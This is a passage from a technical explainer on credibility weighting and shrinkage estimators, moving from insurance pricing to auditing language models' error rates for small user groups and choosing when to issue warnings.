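Setting $b = 1$ and $c = -\log k$ gives back $E/(E+k)$. With a smaller $b$, the weight rises more slowly as data accumulate, which is equivalent to using a larger $k$ for larger clients. Other traits, such as the client's industry, can be added to the formula in the same way as $\log E$.

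The record itself becomes an average that discounts older years:

$$\text{own record} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda^{\,j-1} C_j}{\sum_j \lambda^{\,j-1} E_j},$$

where $C_j$ and $E_j$ are the claims and premiums of $j$ years ago. At $\lambda = 1$ every year counts equally per dollar of premium, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ each year counts half as much as the one after it. Morris estimates $\lambda$, the weight and the complement together in a single fit, with a separate $\lambda$ for each third of the companies. The estimates were 0.60 for small companies, 0.84 for medium ones and 0.13 for large ones, although the difference between small and medium is well within the margin of error. For large companies, only the latest year mattered much.

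The new method's squared prediction error was 25% lower than the standard formula's, with a 90% interval from 7% to 42%. Most of the gain came from discounting old data. When Morris improved the standard formula one step at a time, using separate values of $k$ reduced the error by 6%, using a complement that varied with company size reduced it by about 2 percentage points more, and discounting old years reduced it by another 17.5 points. The improved formula's error was then within 2.5% of the new method's.

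These figures weight each company by its premiums, and the small companies collected only 1.2% of total premiums. For small companies, using separate values of $k$ alone cut the error by 41%, slightly more than the full method's 38%. Someone who mainly wants better predictions for clients with little data might therefore get most of the benefit from the simpler change.

The fitted weights for all companies were between 0.61 and 0.67, so the amount of data hardly affected how much a record counted. This is surprising because credibility theory normally gives larger records more weight. Morris left out companies without ten full years of data, many of them small, and the small companies that remained may have been unusually steady, which could explain the result. An AI developer who estimated the weight only from long-standing users could make the same mistake and trust new users' short records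 too much.

The gain also did not carry over reliably to general liability insurance. The version that did best on motor insurance had an error 1.3% higher than the standard formula's. Another version's error was 4.4% lower, but it was the best of many that Morris tried on the same test data. Even in motor insurance, the records of medium-sized companies stopped being informative. In the years used for fitting, a one-point difference in one year's loss ratio went with a 0.36-point difference in the next year's, but in the test years it went with a difference of only 0.03 points. The method still gave those records a weight of about 0.64 because it had learned the weight from the earlier years.

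Morris's method can use an existing pricing model's output as its complement, but in these tests the complement was a benchmark that varied only with company size. A strong model would probably leave smaller lasting errors, and the 25% figure does not show how much a person's own record would improve its predictions.

### Learning from the wider population first

A developer can also train a model on data from a wide population and then continue training on the smaller group's data, which is known as transfer learning. This method has no explicit $Z$, and the smaller group's influence depends on how long the second round of training lasts and how strongly it changes the model.

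The actuarial counterpart is hierarchical credibility, which arranges clients in a tree. Each estimate blends a record with the estimate one level up:

$$\text{estimate}_{\text{person}} = Z_1\,\bar X_{\text{person}} + (1-Z_1)\big[Z_2\,\bar X_{\text{group}} + (1-Z_2)\,\mu\big].$$

For an AI model, the levels might be all users, speakers of one language, and a single speaker. A speaker with no record has $Z_1 = 0$ and gets the estimate for their language, which already combines that language's record with the record of all users.

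Actuaries have compared machine-learning methods with credibility models on crop insurance data from a European pool, predicting claims for one company in the final year of the data. The company had about 82,000 records, and the whole market, including that company, had 748,000. Gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, did best among the machine-learning methods. Its average error was 249 claims per record when trained on the company's data alone, 187 when trained on the market's, and 179 when it started from the market model's predictions and was then trained on the company's data. The best hierarchical credibility model had errors of 267, 199 and 246 in the same three cases.

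Most of the improvement therefore came from the market data. The second round of training slightly reduced boosting's average error but raised its root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, by about 4%. Hierarchical credibility performed similarly to boosting on market data but got much worse when the company was added as an extra level in the tree, possibly because the company's own record then received too much weight. So adding a personal or local record can make predictions worse even when the method has a formula for limiting that record's influence.

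Forecasting death rates raises the same problem when a population is too small to model alone, because a few more or fewer deaths can change the observed rate a lot. Actuaries have stabilised such rates by combining them with the average of neighbouring populations, and have also built credibility weights into standard mortality models. The result depends on which neighbours are used, since a nearby population with different habits or health care may be a worse choice than a distant one with similar mortality.

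### Blending inside the network

The methods described so far combine two finished estimates. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Credibility Transformer*, instead do the blending inside a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. Their network predicts how often French car insurance policies lead to a claim, using nine facts about each policy. These include the driver's age, the brand of car, the region and the bonus-malus score, a rating that French insurers raise after claims. Only that score reflects the driver's own record, so "individual information" here mostly means a description of the person and the car.

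The network summarises each policy in a list of numbers called a CLS token. It computes one version of the token before it has used any facts about the policy, $c_{\text{prior}}$, and another after it has combined them, $c_{\text{policy}}$. In each training step it passes on

$$c = Z\,c_{\text{policy}} + (1-Z)\,c_{\text{prior}},$$

where $Z$ is randomly 1 or 0. In the first version of the network, $Z$ is 1 in 90% of steps. In the other 10% the network has to predict without knowing anything about the policy, and the best it can do is predict the average claim rate. When Richman and colleagues set $Z$ to 0 after training, the network did predict 7.35% for every policy, the average in its training data.

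For actual predictions they set $Z$ to 1, which switches the blend off. Leaving it at 90% made the predictions slightly worse. This $Z$ therefore affects how the network learns, and it is the same for every policy, however unusual.

A second blend remains active in the transformer's "attention" weights, which add up to 1 and determine how it combines pieces of information. Richman and colleagues interpret the weight on the CLS token itself as the share given to the collective average. In one trained network, this share averaged about 6.5% and never went much above 12.5%. The network computes the share from the policy's details and doesn't count how many similar policies it has seen, so a low share isn't evidence that the training data contained many policies like the current one.

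Padayachy and colleagues extend the design by giving the network other policies whose outcomes are known. For each policy it prices, their system finds the 64 most similar policies in the training data, measured by their CLS tokens. It then pools the best matches for a batch of 200 policies into a context of up to 1,000. Each context policy's number of claims, weighted by $w/(w+k)$, is added to that policy's token, where $w$ is the time insured. Attention then determines how much each context policy contributes to a prediction.

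Both teams used the same French data, with about 610,000 policies for training and 68,000 for testing. The table gives the loss on the test policies, a measure of how badly the predicted claim rates fit the actual claims. Each transformer result comes from averaging the predictions of several trained networks.

| Method | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The average claim rate for every policy | 25.445 |
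| Standard regression model | 24.102 |
| Ordinary neural networks, averaged | 23.783 |
| Credibility Transformer, first version | 23.711 |
| In-context version | 23.676 |
| Larger transformer without the random blend | 23.607 |
| Larger transformer with the random blend | 23.577 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the random blend, which is small. The blend reduced the loss by 0.030, whereas the larger transformer without it reduced the loss by 1.838 compared with predicting the average claim rate. For single networks, the blend made a difference of 0.019, less than the typical variation between training runs. All three blending rates that Richman and colleagues tried did better than no blending, which suggests the benefit is real.

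It is harder to tell how much the in-context version gains from similar policies, because it also has about 46,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 1,746 in the first Credibility Transformer, and goes through additional rounds of training. Padayachy and colleagues suggest that this further training may find patterns that the first round stopped too early to learn. The larger transformer also has a lower loss even when it doesn't look up similar policies.

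For ten example policies, adding the known outcomes usually reduced the distance to the closest match by 10–40%, and the reduction was greatest for rare combinations, such as a very old driver with a particular brand of car. This distance is measured between the network's own tokens, and two policies can be close by that measure but still have different risks. Ten examples are also too few to show whether predictions for rare combinations became more accurate.

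### New users and low weights

The correction doesn't change the model's prediction for a first-time user unless a record exists elsewhere. A broker may have a new client's past claims, and a hospital may receive a patient's file from another hospital. Morris's formula can weight such a record immediately, whereas a mixed-effects model, the usual statistical alternative, has to be refitted to include the new client. Without such a record, the prediction has to rely on a group estimate or on similar people, as in the hierarchical and in-context methods. Those methods work less well for an atypical user, because even the closest matches may not be very similar.

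The results above measure average accuracy, nearly all of it on insurance data. They do not test whether a low $Z$ identifies wrong predictions, and the blood-sugar example gives reason to doubt that it would. With the first model and four recorded meals, $Z$ is 0.5 and the typical error remaining in the patient's estimated average, $\sqrt{(1-Z)\,a}$, is 10.6 mg/dL. With the better model, $Z$ falls to 0.31, but the typical error also falls, to 8.3 mg/dL.

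Within a single model, a lower $Z$ means a larger error on average because fewer meals have been recorded. But under the first model, two new patients both have $Z = 0$ and an expected error of 15, even if one digests food normally and the other has a condition that delays digestion and makes the model wrong by 40. A warning based on $Z$ alone would therefore flag both or neither.

Developers also have to estimate the spread of outcomes to say how far a particular outcome may lie from a corrected prediction, and this estimate is easy to get wrong for small clients. Morris first assumed that the spread, relative to the prediction, was the same for all companies, and calculated ranges meant to contain 95% of actual loss ratios. The ranges contained 83% of the loss ratios for large companies but only 55% for small ones. When Morris let the spread vary with company size, the figure rose to 89%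 for both groups.

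## Estimating a model's error rate for a small group

Credibility weighting can't average two drafts of a letter, but an auditor can mark each draft as acceptable or not. The method then combines the error rate from a particular group's marks with the population's error rate. The result estimates how often the model's output is wrong for that group, which is the information needed for a warning, and the output itself is unchanged. In the running example, combining 3 errors in 15 answers with a population rate of 8% gave an estimated error rate of 11%.

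The population rate doesn't account for anything else the auditor knows about the group. If most of the group's questions are about medicine, and the model does badly on medicine, 8% is too low a starting point regardless of the results on the 15 answers.

### A regression as the complement

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, ran the first broad test of this idea on language models. They compared three ways of estimating a model's accuracy on a group of questions. The direct estimate is the accuracy observed in the group's own sample. The regression estimate learns from all the groups how accuracy depends on their features, and predicts each group's accuracy from those. The empirical Bayes estimate blends the two:

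$$Z_g\,\bar X_g + (1 - Z_g)\,f(x_g), \qquad Z_g = \frac{a}{a + \sigma_g^2}.$$

Here $\bar X_g$ is the observed rate in group $g$, $f(x_g)$ is the regression's prediction and $\sigma_g^2$ is the chance variance of the observed rate. With $n$ answers that variance is $v/n$, and the weight becomes $n/(n+k)$, as in Bühlmann's formula. The only difference is that $a$ now measures how far the groups' true rates lie from the regression's predictions rather than from the population mean.

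Fogliato and colleagues estimate $a$ much as Bühlmann's method does, but from the gaps between observed and predicted rates. They fit the regression on half of the groups and measure the gaps in the other half, because gaps measured on the groups used for fitting would be too small. They then swap the halves and repeat.

Suppose that in the running example a regression's predictions of the groups' error rates are typically off by 2 percentage points, while the population mean is off by 4. Then $a$ falls from 0.0016 to 0.0004, $k$ rises from 45 to 180, and 15 answers get a weight of 0.08. If the regression predicts 12% for the group with three errors, the estimate is 12.6%, with a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 before. As in the blood-sugar example, a better complement lowers both the weight on the group's own data and the error of the estimate.

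### Results on language models

Fogliato and colleagues used four small models: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini and OpenLLaMA 3B. Their main test covered a dozen multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common sense. The groups were mostly topics or tasks, but where a dataset had no categories, an algorithm clustered its questions by similarity. Each dataset had at least 40 groups, and some had more than 200. The researchers drew a small sample, computed all three estimates, compared them with the accuracy on the full dataset, and repeated this 1,000 times.

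On average, the blend's mean squared error was 30% below the direct estimate's and 20% below the regression's. Its 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct estimate's and in most cases contained the true value at least 90% of the time, although their coverage is guaranteed only on average over groups. The regression was usually more accurate than the direct estimate in groups of up to 15 questions and less accurate in larger ones, while the blend stayed close to whichever was better.

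Another test used the same number of sampled answers for every group. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by the direct estimate's, for the median dataset.

| Answers per group | Regression | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

These gains are much smaller than in the running example, where blending cuts the squared error by three quarters. With the best weight, the blend's expected squared error is $(1-Z)\,a$, which equals $Z \times v/n$. Since $v/n$ is the direct estimate's expected squared error, the ratio of the blend's error to the direct estimate's is $Z$. A ratio of 0.81 at ten answers therefore means that the best weight on a group's own record was at most about 0.81, because errors in estimating the weight can only raise the ratio. In the running example, the best weight with 15 answers is 0.25.

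Error rates probably differ far more between benchmark topics than between the groups in the example. When groups differ that much, an auditor learns more about a group's error rate from even ten of its own answers than from the other groups' results. The gain for user groups depends on how much their error rates differ, which a test on topics can't measure.

The regression's inputs were numerical summaries of the questions' text, the models' confidence scores, and labels for the task and the model. When Fogliato and colleagues removed these one kind at a time, only the model labels and the confidence scores made much difference. For any one model, the regression predicted nearly the same accuracy on every topic, so the blend was close to ordinary credibility weighting with the model's own average as the complement.

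The direct estimate was the most accurate on one set of tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, in which the models had to produce an exact text. Its typical error was 3.2 percentage points, against 4.0 for the blend and 14 for the regression. Most BIG-bench groups are large, so blending could reduce the error only slightly. Ideal weights would not have increased it, which suggests that the estimated weights were inaccurate. On two other text benchmarks, the blend's squared error was lower than the direct estimate's, by 55% on SQuAD2.0 and 21% on TriviaQA.

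*Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a review of empirical Bayes methods in economics, notes that standard shrinkage improves average accuracy even when its usual assumptions fail, provided that the outliers do not have larger standard errors than the rest. That condition can easily fail in an audit of a model, because the groups with the fewest checked answers may also have the most unusual error rates. In that case, using a single $a$ for all groups pulls the small ones too close to the complement.

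In a simulation of school test scores in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), heavy shrinkage towards the overall mean had an average error of 6.8 points for groups of three pupils or fewer, compared with 19.3 for a method that borrows more selectively. But the simulation had placed those groups' true means near the overall mean, which favours heavy shrinkage. Among groups whose true means differed from the overall mean, the selective method was more accurate for those with more than ten sampled pupils.

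All four language models are now old, and newer ones make fewer errors on such questions. An auditor of a current model has to estimate $k$ again, because both the chance variation and the differences between groups will have changed. The lower error rate alone doesn't make the method better or worse.

### What the complement has to know

The newest test suggests that most of the benefit comes from a well-informed complement. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 checked answers for each. Their weight has the same form as the one above. They borrowed their method from survey statistics, where agencies have long estimated figures such as incomes in small districts from a national sample.

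The direct estimate's typical error was 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking it towards a common mean barely helped. The best version also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. This cut the error to 5.9 points, which roughly halved the squared error.

Kawano and colleagues used this measure of difficulty twice. It served as the complement, by predicting Phi-4's accuracy on each type of task, and it also corrected the direct estimate. If $f$ is the difficulty measure, the corrected estimate is

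$$\bar X_g + \lambda\,\big(\text{mean of } f \text{ over all the group's questions} - \text{mean of } f \text{ over the checked ones}\big).$$

If the checked questions happened to be easier than the group's questions as a whole, the correction lowers the estimated accuracy. The factor $\lambda$ reflects how well $f$ predicts the outcome. Prediction-powered inference, a common version of the method, fixes $\lambda$ at 1. With a weak predictor, this gave an error of 10.6 points, higher than with no correction.

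A predictor that does well on single answers may still be a poor complement. Kawano and colleagues tried replacing the difficulty measure with the answers of one earlier model, either a mathematics specialist or a small generalist. The two predicted about equally well whether Phi-4 would get a particular question right, but the generalist was much better at predicting which types of task Phi-4 would do badly on. AI judges, which developers increasingly use to mark answers, could have the same weakness as the specialist. A judge that is usually right may still miss the differences between groups that the complement has to capture.

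Deployed systems rarely have a record of how earlier models handled the same questions. Kawano and colleagues studied that case with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They used a tenth of the ratings to estimate average satisfaction for 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type. Adding an AI judge's scores and simple facts such as response length reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. For the quarter of combinations with the least precise direct estimates, the intervals narrowed from 15 points to 7.

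PRISM has about 46 ratings per participant, enough to treat each person as a group and estimate how well the chatbots serve them. Kawano and colleagues grouped the ratings by chatbot and conversation type instead, so they did not test how well the method would work for single users.

### Tests on groups of people

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested shrinkage in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, using a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They wanted to estimate the model's accuracy for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Even in an audit of 5,000 patients, nearly half of these groups had fewer than 25 people, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

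Structured regression does the shrinking inside a single regression. Each group gets a list of features $\phi_g$, which marks its race, its age band, its gender and the exact combination, and can include clinical facts such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. The method then chooses coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_g \frac{(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi_g - \bar X_g)^2}{\sigma_g^2} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

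The first term favours estimates close to the observed rates, especially in groups with plenty of data. The second penalises large coefficients, with a weight set by this $\lambda$. Every group gets its direct estimate if there is no penalty, and the same estimate as every other group if the penalty is very large. In between, the estimate for older Hispanic women draws on data for older people, Hispanic people and women, and it departs from the pattern in those broader groups only if doing so improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The method has no explicit $Z$, so an auditor can't read off how much a group's own record contributed.

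Herlihy and colleagues repeated the audit 20 times, treating the results on nearly 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a James–Stein estimator were all much more accurate than the direct estimate, above all for groups of 25 or fewer. The three differed little, though structured regression tended to do best in small groups and empirical Bayes was marginally ahead in large ones. Fogliato and colleagues also found these two methods about equally precise on language models. The choice between shrinkage methods therefore seems to matter less than the information they borrow.

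Fogliato and colleagues also tested groups of people, in eight prediction tasks that included income, criminal reoffending and school grades. The blend was more accurate than the direct estimate in all eight tasks and at least as accurate as the regression in six. It was less accurate than the regression on reoffending and mathematics grades. Those two tasks had fewer than ten groups each, which is too few to estimate $a$ well, as the calculations for the running example showed.

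In *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), the most useful complement came from other organisations. Several clients often use the same model, and each audits it on its own data. *SureMap* simulated this with a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model was trained on Californians and audited separately in 50 other states and territories, for groups defined by race, sex and age. When each audit's estimates also drew on the other audits, a typical state's estimates had half the error of the direct estimates, and only two states did worse.

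A hospital with six patients from a group could use this method to combine its results with other hospitals' results for the same group, instead of with its own results for other groups. The hospitals would have to share only each group's error rate and size and a common estimate of the chance variation, not patient records. In the experiments, results from one other client were enough to improve on the best estimates from a single client's data.

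Khodak and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3 70B, on a similar income task without data from other clients. Their method was again more accurate than the direct estimate, and the improvement was largest for small groups. They warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, which can make a model seem fairer than it is.

### Weighting tasks by how often people need them

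A group's error rate also depends on what its members ask. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, account for this with a statistical model called HIP-LLM. It sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Its estimate for each subdomain draws on results from other subdomains only if they are in the same domain.

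Within a domain, the success rates of the subdomains follow a beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and strength $\nu$. If both were known, this would be exact credibility again, with $\nu$ in place of $k$. HIP-LLM treats $\mu$ and $\nu$ as uncertain and uses the data to update an assessor's prior beliefs about them. The assessor can give these beliefs as ranges, such as a success rate between 80% and 90%, held with as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would give.

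A simplified calculation shows how such ranges affect the estimate for a small group. It treats each combination of $\mu$ and $\nu$ as fixed and applies it to the group with 3 errors in 15 answers. The estimated error rate runs from 11.3% for an optimistic and confident assessor to 20% for a pessimistic one. The tolerance of 15% lies inside that range, so assessors would disagree about whether the rate is too high. With 30 errors in 150 answers, the range is 16–20%, and all of these assessors would agree that it is.

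HIP-LLM then averages the success rates, weighting each task by how often people need it. It reports a band of possible distributions for each subdomain, each domain and the model as a whole, as well as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. The four models in the study had an expected success rate of roughly 80–87% on a single task, so the chance of ten successes in a row is only about 11–25%.

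The weights for expected use can matter more than the choice of model. In Zhao's example, which uses the same pair of reading tests, changing the mix of questions roughly tripled GPT-4o's error rate but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from about 11% to 15%.

Such weights could also provide a complement for people with no audit record. If a clinic knows what its new users will ask, it can average the model's error rates on those tasks, weighted by how often each task will come up. This assumes that the model handles a task equally well regardless of who asks, and Yang's results for African American English show that it may not.

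HIP-LLM's tests give little evidence of its accuracy for small groups. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and the correct usage weights, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. A simple model that did not borrow between subdomains gave 57.8%, inside that range. The smallest subdomain had 100 answers, far more than many user groups would have, and each domain had only two subdomains to borrow from. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also took the usage weights from the sizes of the benchmarks, not from records of what people ask.

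### Which answers belong in the record

All these methods need the chance variance of a group's observed error rate, which is hard to estimate for a small group. The obvious formula for an observed error rate $\bar X$ is $\bar X(1-\bar X)/n$. For a group with no errors in 15 answers, this gives zero, so the record gets a weight of 1 and the estimated error rate is 0%. For the group with three errors, it gives more than twice the average chance variance across groups, which lowers the weight from 0.25 to 0.13 and the estimate from 11% to 9.6%. When error rates are low, the formula therefore gives too much weight to good records and too little to bad ones. Both errors lower the estimated error rate, which is the wrong direction for a warning. Bühlmann's method avoids this by averaging the variance over all groups. Herlihy and colleagues also pool the variance, and found that intervals for the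 direct estimate contained the true value about as often as they should, whereas intervals based on separate variances missed it too often.

Counting answers can also overstate how much evidence a record contains. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 recordings that companies' speech-recognition systems had transcribed. Only 105 people had made the recordings, and a system that mistranscribes someone once is likely to do so again. When every recording was treated as independent, the data seemed to show that race and gender combined to produce errors beyond their separate effects, but the evidence for this disappeared when the analysis used one average per speaker.

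Statisticians allow for such repetition by dividing $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If the 15 answers in the running example came from three people, five each, with a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about 7 independent answers, and the weight would fall from 0.25 to 0.13.

More data doesn't correct a biased sample. Companies often check the responses that users complain about, which are worse than average. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with PRISM by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled. The resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Credibility weighting makes the bias harder to notice, because $Z$ approaches 1 as complaints accumulate, leaving little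 weight on the complement, which might have offset some of the bias. Auditors can avoid the problem by sampling at random from all the responses the group received, although they will then spend much of their time on responses that nobody complained about.

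## Turning the estimate into a warning

The credibility weight $Z$ measures how much a group's record deserves to count, not whether the model's output is right. To decide when to warn, an auditor therefore needs a rule that says which number to look at and where to draw the line. There are four obvious candidates:

- The low-weight rule: warn when $Z$ is small, say below 0.5.
- The blended-rate rule: warn when the blended error rate exceeds the tolerance of 15%.
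- The probability rule: warn when the chance that the group's true error rate exceeds 15% is too high, say above 10%.
- The cost rule: warn when relying on an output costs more on average than having a person check it. Suppose a check costs \$5 and an undetected error \$50.

The probability rule needs a full distribution for the group's true error rate. The running example can use the beta distribution with parameters 3.6 and 41.4 again. Adding the group's 3 errors to the first parameter and its 12 right answers to the second, as Ji, Logan and colleagues did in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) to estimate a model's accuracy group by group, gives 6.6 and 53.4, so

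$$P(\Theta > 0.15) = \frac{\int_{0.15}^{1}\theta^{5.6}(1-\theta)^{52.4}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1}\theta^{5.6}(1-\theta)^{52.4}\,d\theta} \approx 0.157.$$

For a group with no data, the same calculation with 3.6 and 41.4 gives 0.059. The table shows all four rules applied to these two groups and two others.

| Group's record | $Z$ (warn below 0.5) | Blended rate (warn above 15%) | Chance of exceeding 15% (warn above 10%) | Expected cost per output (warn above \$5) |
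|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 0: warn | 8% | 5.9% | \$4.00 |
| 15 answers, none wrong | 0.25: warn | 6% | 1.0% | \$3.00 |
| 15 answers, 3 wrong | 0.25: warn | 11% | 15.7%: warn | \$5.50: warn |
| 405 answers, 81 wrong | 0.9 | 18.8%: warn | 98%: warn | \$9.40: warn |

### What each rule catches

Only the low-weight rule is sure to trigger a warning for the group with no data, because the other three rules fall back on the population's figures. But it also triggers one for the group with 15 right answers out of 15, and it misses the group with 81 errors in 405, the only group here that the model almost certainly serves badly.

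The low-weight rule would also produce more warnings when the complement improves, because a better complement lowers $Z$ even as it makes the estimate more accurate. An auditor can avoid this by basing the warning on the typical error, $\sqrt{(1-Z)\,a}$. Even then, the rule only detects a lack of evidence, so users should probably see a message like "we have hardly tested this model for people like you" rather than one that suggests the answer is bad.

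The blended-rate rule is the least likely to warn about small groups, although it looks like the natural choice. The group's raw rate of 20% would have triggered a warning, but its blended rate of 11% does not. With 15 answers, the blended rate passes 15% only at the sixth error. The strict test, which ignores the other groups, also needs six errors to show with 95% confidence that the group's rate is above 15%, so blending has not made the warning any more sensitive than that test.

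The probability rule triggers a warning for the same group because a 15.7% chance of an unacceptable error rate may be too high, even if the best single estimate is acceptable. The choice of a 10% limit depends on how harmful the two possible mistakes are. If failing to warn about a bad group is nine times as harmful as warning about a good one, the auditor minimises expected harm by warning whenever the chance exceeds $1/(1+9)$, or 10%. If it is four times as harmful, the limit is 20% and the group with three errors gets no warning.

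This rule is also more sensitive to the assumed distribution, because the answer depends on the curve's upper tail, where there are few groups to show its shape. Two curves with the same mean and variance give the same blended rate but can give quite different chances of exceeding 15%.

Under the cost rule, the expected cost of relying on one output is the estimated error rate times the cost of an error, here $0.11 \times \$50 = \$5.50$. This calculation uses only the average rate, so the cost rule is the blended-rate rule with a tolerance of $5/50$, or 10%. It assumes that checkers find every error. If they miss one error in five, a check prevents only \$40 of damage per error, the tolerance rises to 12.5%, and the group no longer gets a warning.

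Assigning the same cost to every error can also be badly wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya, where payments to landowners depend on a biodiversity score. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the score, while confusing two common and closely related species may hardly change it. The submitted labels gave a score of 8.16, and the expert-corrected labels gave 4.94. An auditor using the cost rule has to record the kind of each error as well as the error rate.

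### Why lists of the worst groups mislead

An auditor may rank the groups and warn about the worst ones instead of applying a fixed limit. The ranking then depends heavily on which rate the auditor uses, because the groups differ in size.

Gelman and Price showed this with maps of cancer rates in US counties in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (1999). They simulated counties whose true rates were unrelated to their populations, then highlighted the 10% with the highest estimates. The average county had 80,000 people, but the highlighted counties averaged 16,000 on the map of raw rates and 190,000 on the map of blended rates, so neither map fairly showed where the true rates were high.

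The cause is the difference in variances. Across groups with $n$ answers each, the raw rates have variance $a + v/n$, which equals $a/Z$, and the blended rates have variance $Za$. Since $Z$ is below 1, the raw rates are more spread out than the true rates and the blended rates are less spread out. Both distortions grow as $n$ gets smaller. In the running example, the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 15 answers per group, the standard deviation is 8 points for the raw rates and 2 for the blended rates. The tolerance is 7 points above the mean, which is 3.5 standard deviations for a blended rate but less than one for a raw rate.

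Among groups with 15 answers, 5.9% have a true rate above 15%, but 13.7% have a raw rate above that level and 0.4% have a blended rate above it. Each blended rate is still the best single guess for its group, but a collection of such guesses isn't a good guide to how many groups are extreme.

Gelman and Price found that lists ranked by the chance of exceeding a limit still depend on sample size, in a way that changes with the limit. With household radon measurements from 274 counties, the dependence almost disappeared when the limit was 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. They advise against choosing a limit for that reason, because the right number would change with every dataset. An auditor sets the limit by what people will tolerate, and has to accept whatever dependence results. Here the dependence is modest for groups that have some data. The 10% limit triggers a warning for 13.7%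 of groups with 15 answers and about one in ten of those with 405, but never for a group with none.

### Choosing which groups to list

Statisticians study this problem under the name ranking and selection. In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) recommend ranking groups by the probability that each truly belongs in the extreme tail, then limiting both the length of the list and the expected share of false entries. The second limit is simple to apply because the expected share is the average, over the list, of each group's chance of being a false entry. A group with a 30% chance of exceeding the tolerance has a 70% chance of being a false entry.

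*Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2016) extends the idea to lists of any length by ranking each unit according to the shortest list on which it would earn a place. The resulting ranking overlaps with the true one as much as possible at every length, and it reduces the influence of sample size without removing it. This helps an auditor who doesn't yet know how many groups there will be time to investigate, but it adds little when the tolerance is fixed.

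A better ranking can't do much about noisy data. Gu and Koenker calculated that when the noise is as large as the real differences, slightly more than half of the units selected as the top tenth do not belong there, even if the statistician knows the exact distribution of true values. In the running example, that much noise corresponds to 45 answers per group. With 225 answers, about 30% of the selections would still be wrong. These figures assume that true values follow a normal curve, and selection gets easier when a few groups are far worse than all the others.

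The choice of ranking rule made little difference on real data either. Gu and Koenker ranked 3,230 US kidney dialysis centres by their patients' mortality in 2004–2006. When they listed the worst 4%, an estimated 54% of the entries were false with raw rates and 52% with the probability ranking. The limit on false entries mattered much more. An official scheme gives its top grade to the best 22% of centres. That would be 711 centres, an estimated 43% of which would not deserve the grade. Allowing at most 20% false entries cut the list to 230. The grades were also unstable, with only about a third of the centres graded worst in one three-year period receiving that grade again in the next.

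The running example shows the same trade-off. Of 1,000 groups with 15 audited answers each, 59 truly exceed the tolerance. The table shows how the results change as the auditor requires more errors before issuing a warning.

| Errors needed for a warning | Chance of exceeding 15% with exactly that many | Groups warned | Of these, truly above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 332 | 45 |
| 3 | 15.7% | 137 | 30 |
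| 4 | 27% | 48 | 16 |
| 5 | 41% | 15 | 7 |
| 6 | 55% | 4 | 2 |

The 10% limit corresponds to the row with three errors. Issuing a warning at three errors finds half of the bad groups, but nearly four in five of the warnings are false. An auditor who wants at least half of the warnings to be correct has to wait for six errors, and then finds only 2 of the 59 bad groups. When all groups have the same number of answers, every sensible ranking puts them in the same order, so no other rule can improve on the table without more data or a better complement.

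### Which answers to check next

If an auditor can afford more checks, the weight shows where they would reduce uncertainty most. The expected squared error of a group's blended estimate is $(1-Z)\,a$, or $ak/(n+k)$, and one more audited answer reduces it by

$$\frac{ak}{(n+k)(n+k+1)}.$$

With $k = 45$, an answer from a group with no record reduces the error 1.8 times as much as an answer from a group with 15 answers, and almost 100 times as much as one from a group with 405 answers. If the aim is an equally good estimate for every group, it therefore makes sense to check the group with the lowest $Z$ first.

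Most work on efficient auditing aims instead to estimate one overall figure with few checks. Lin and colleagues are more likely to draw the next record from a group the more unchecked records it has and the more their outcomes are likely to vary. On 33,403 wildlife records, their method needed 603 checks to estimate the overall share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. It sorts questions by how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and uses more expert labels where the outcome is harder to predict. Both methods save a lot of work, but a group with few cases hardly affects the overall figure, so neither method gives much reason to check it.

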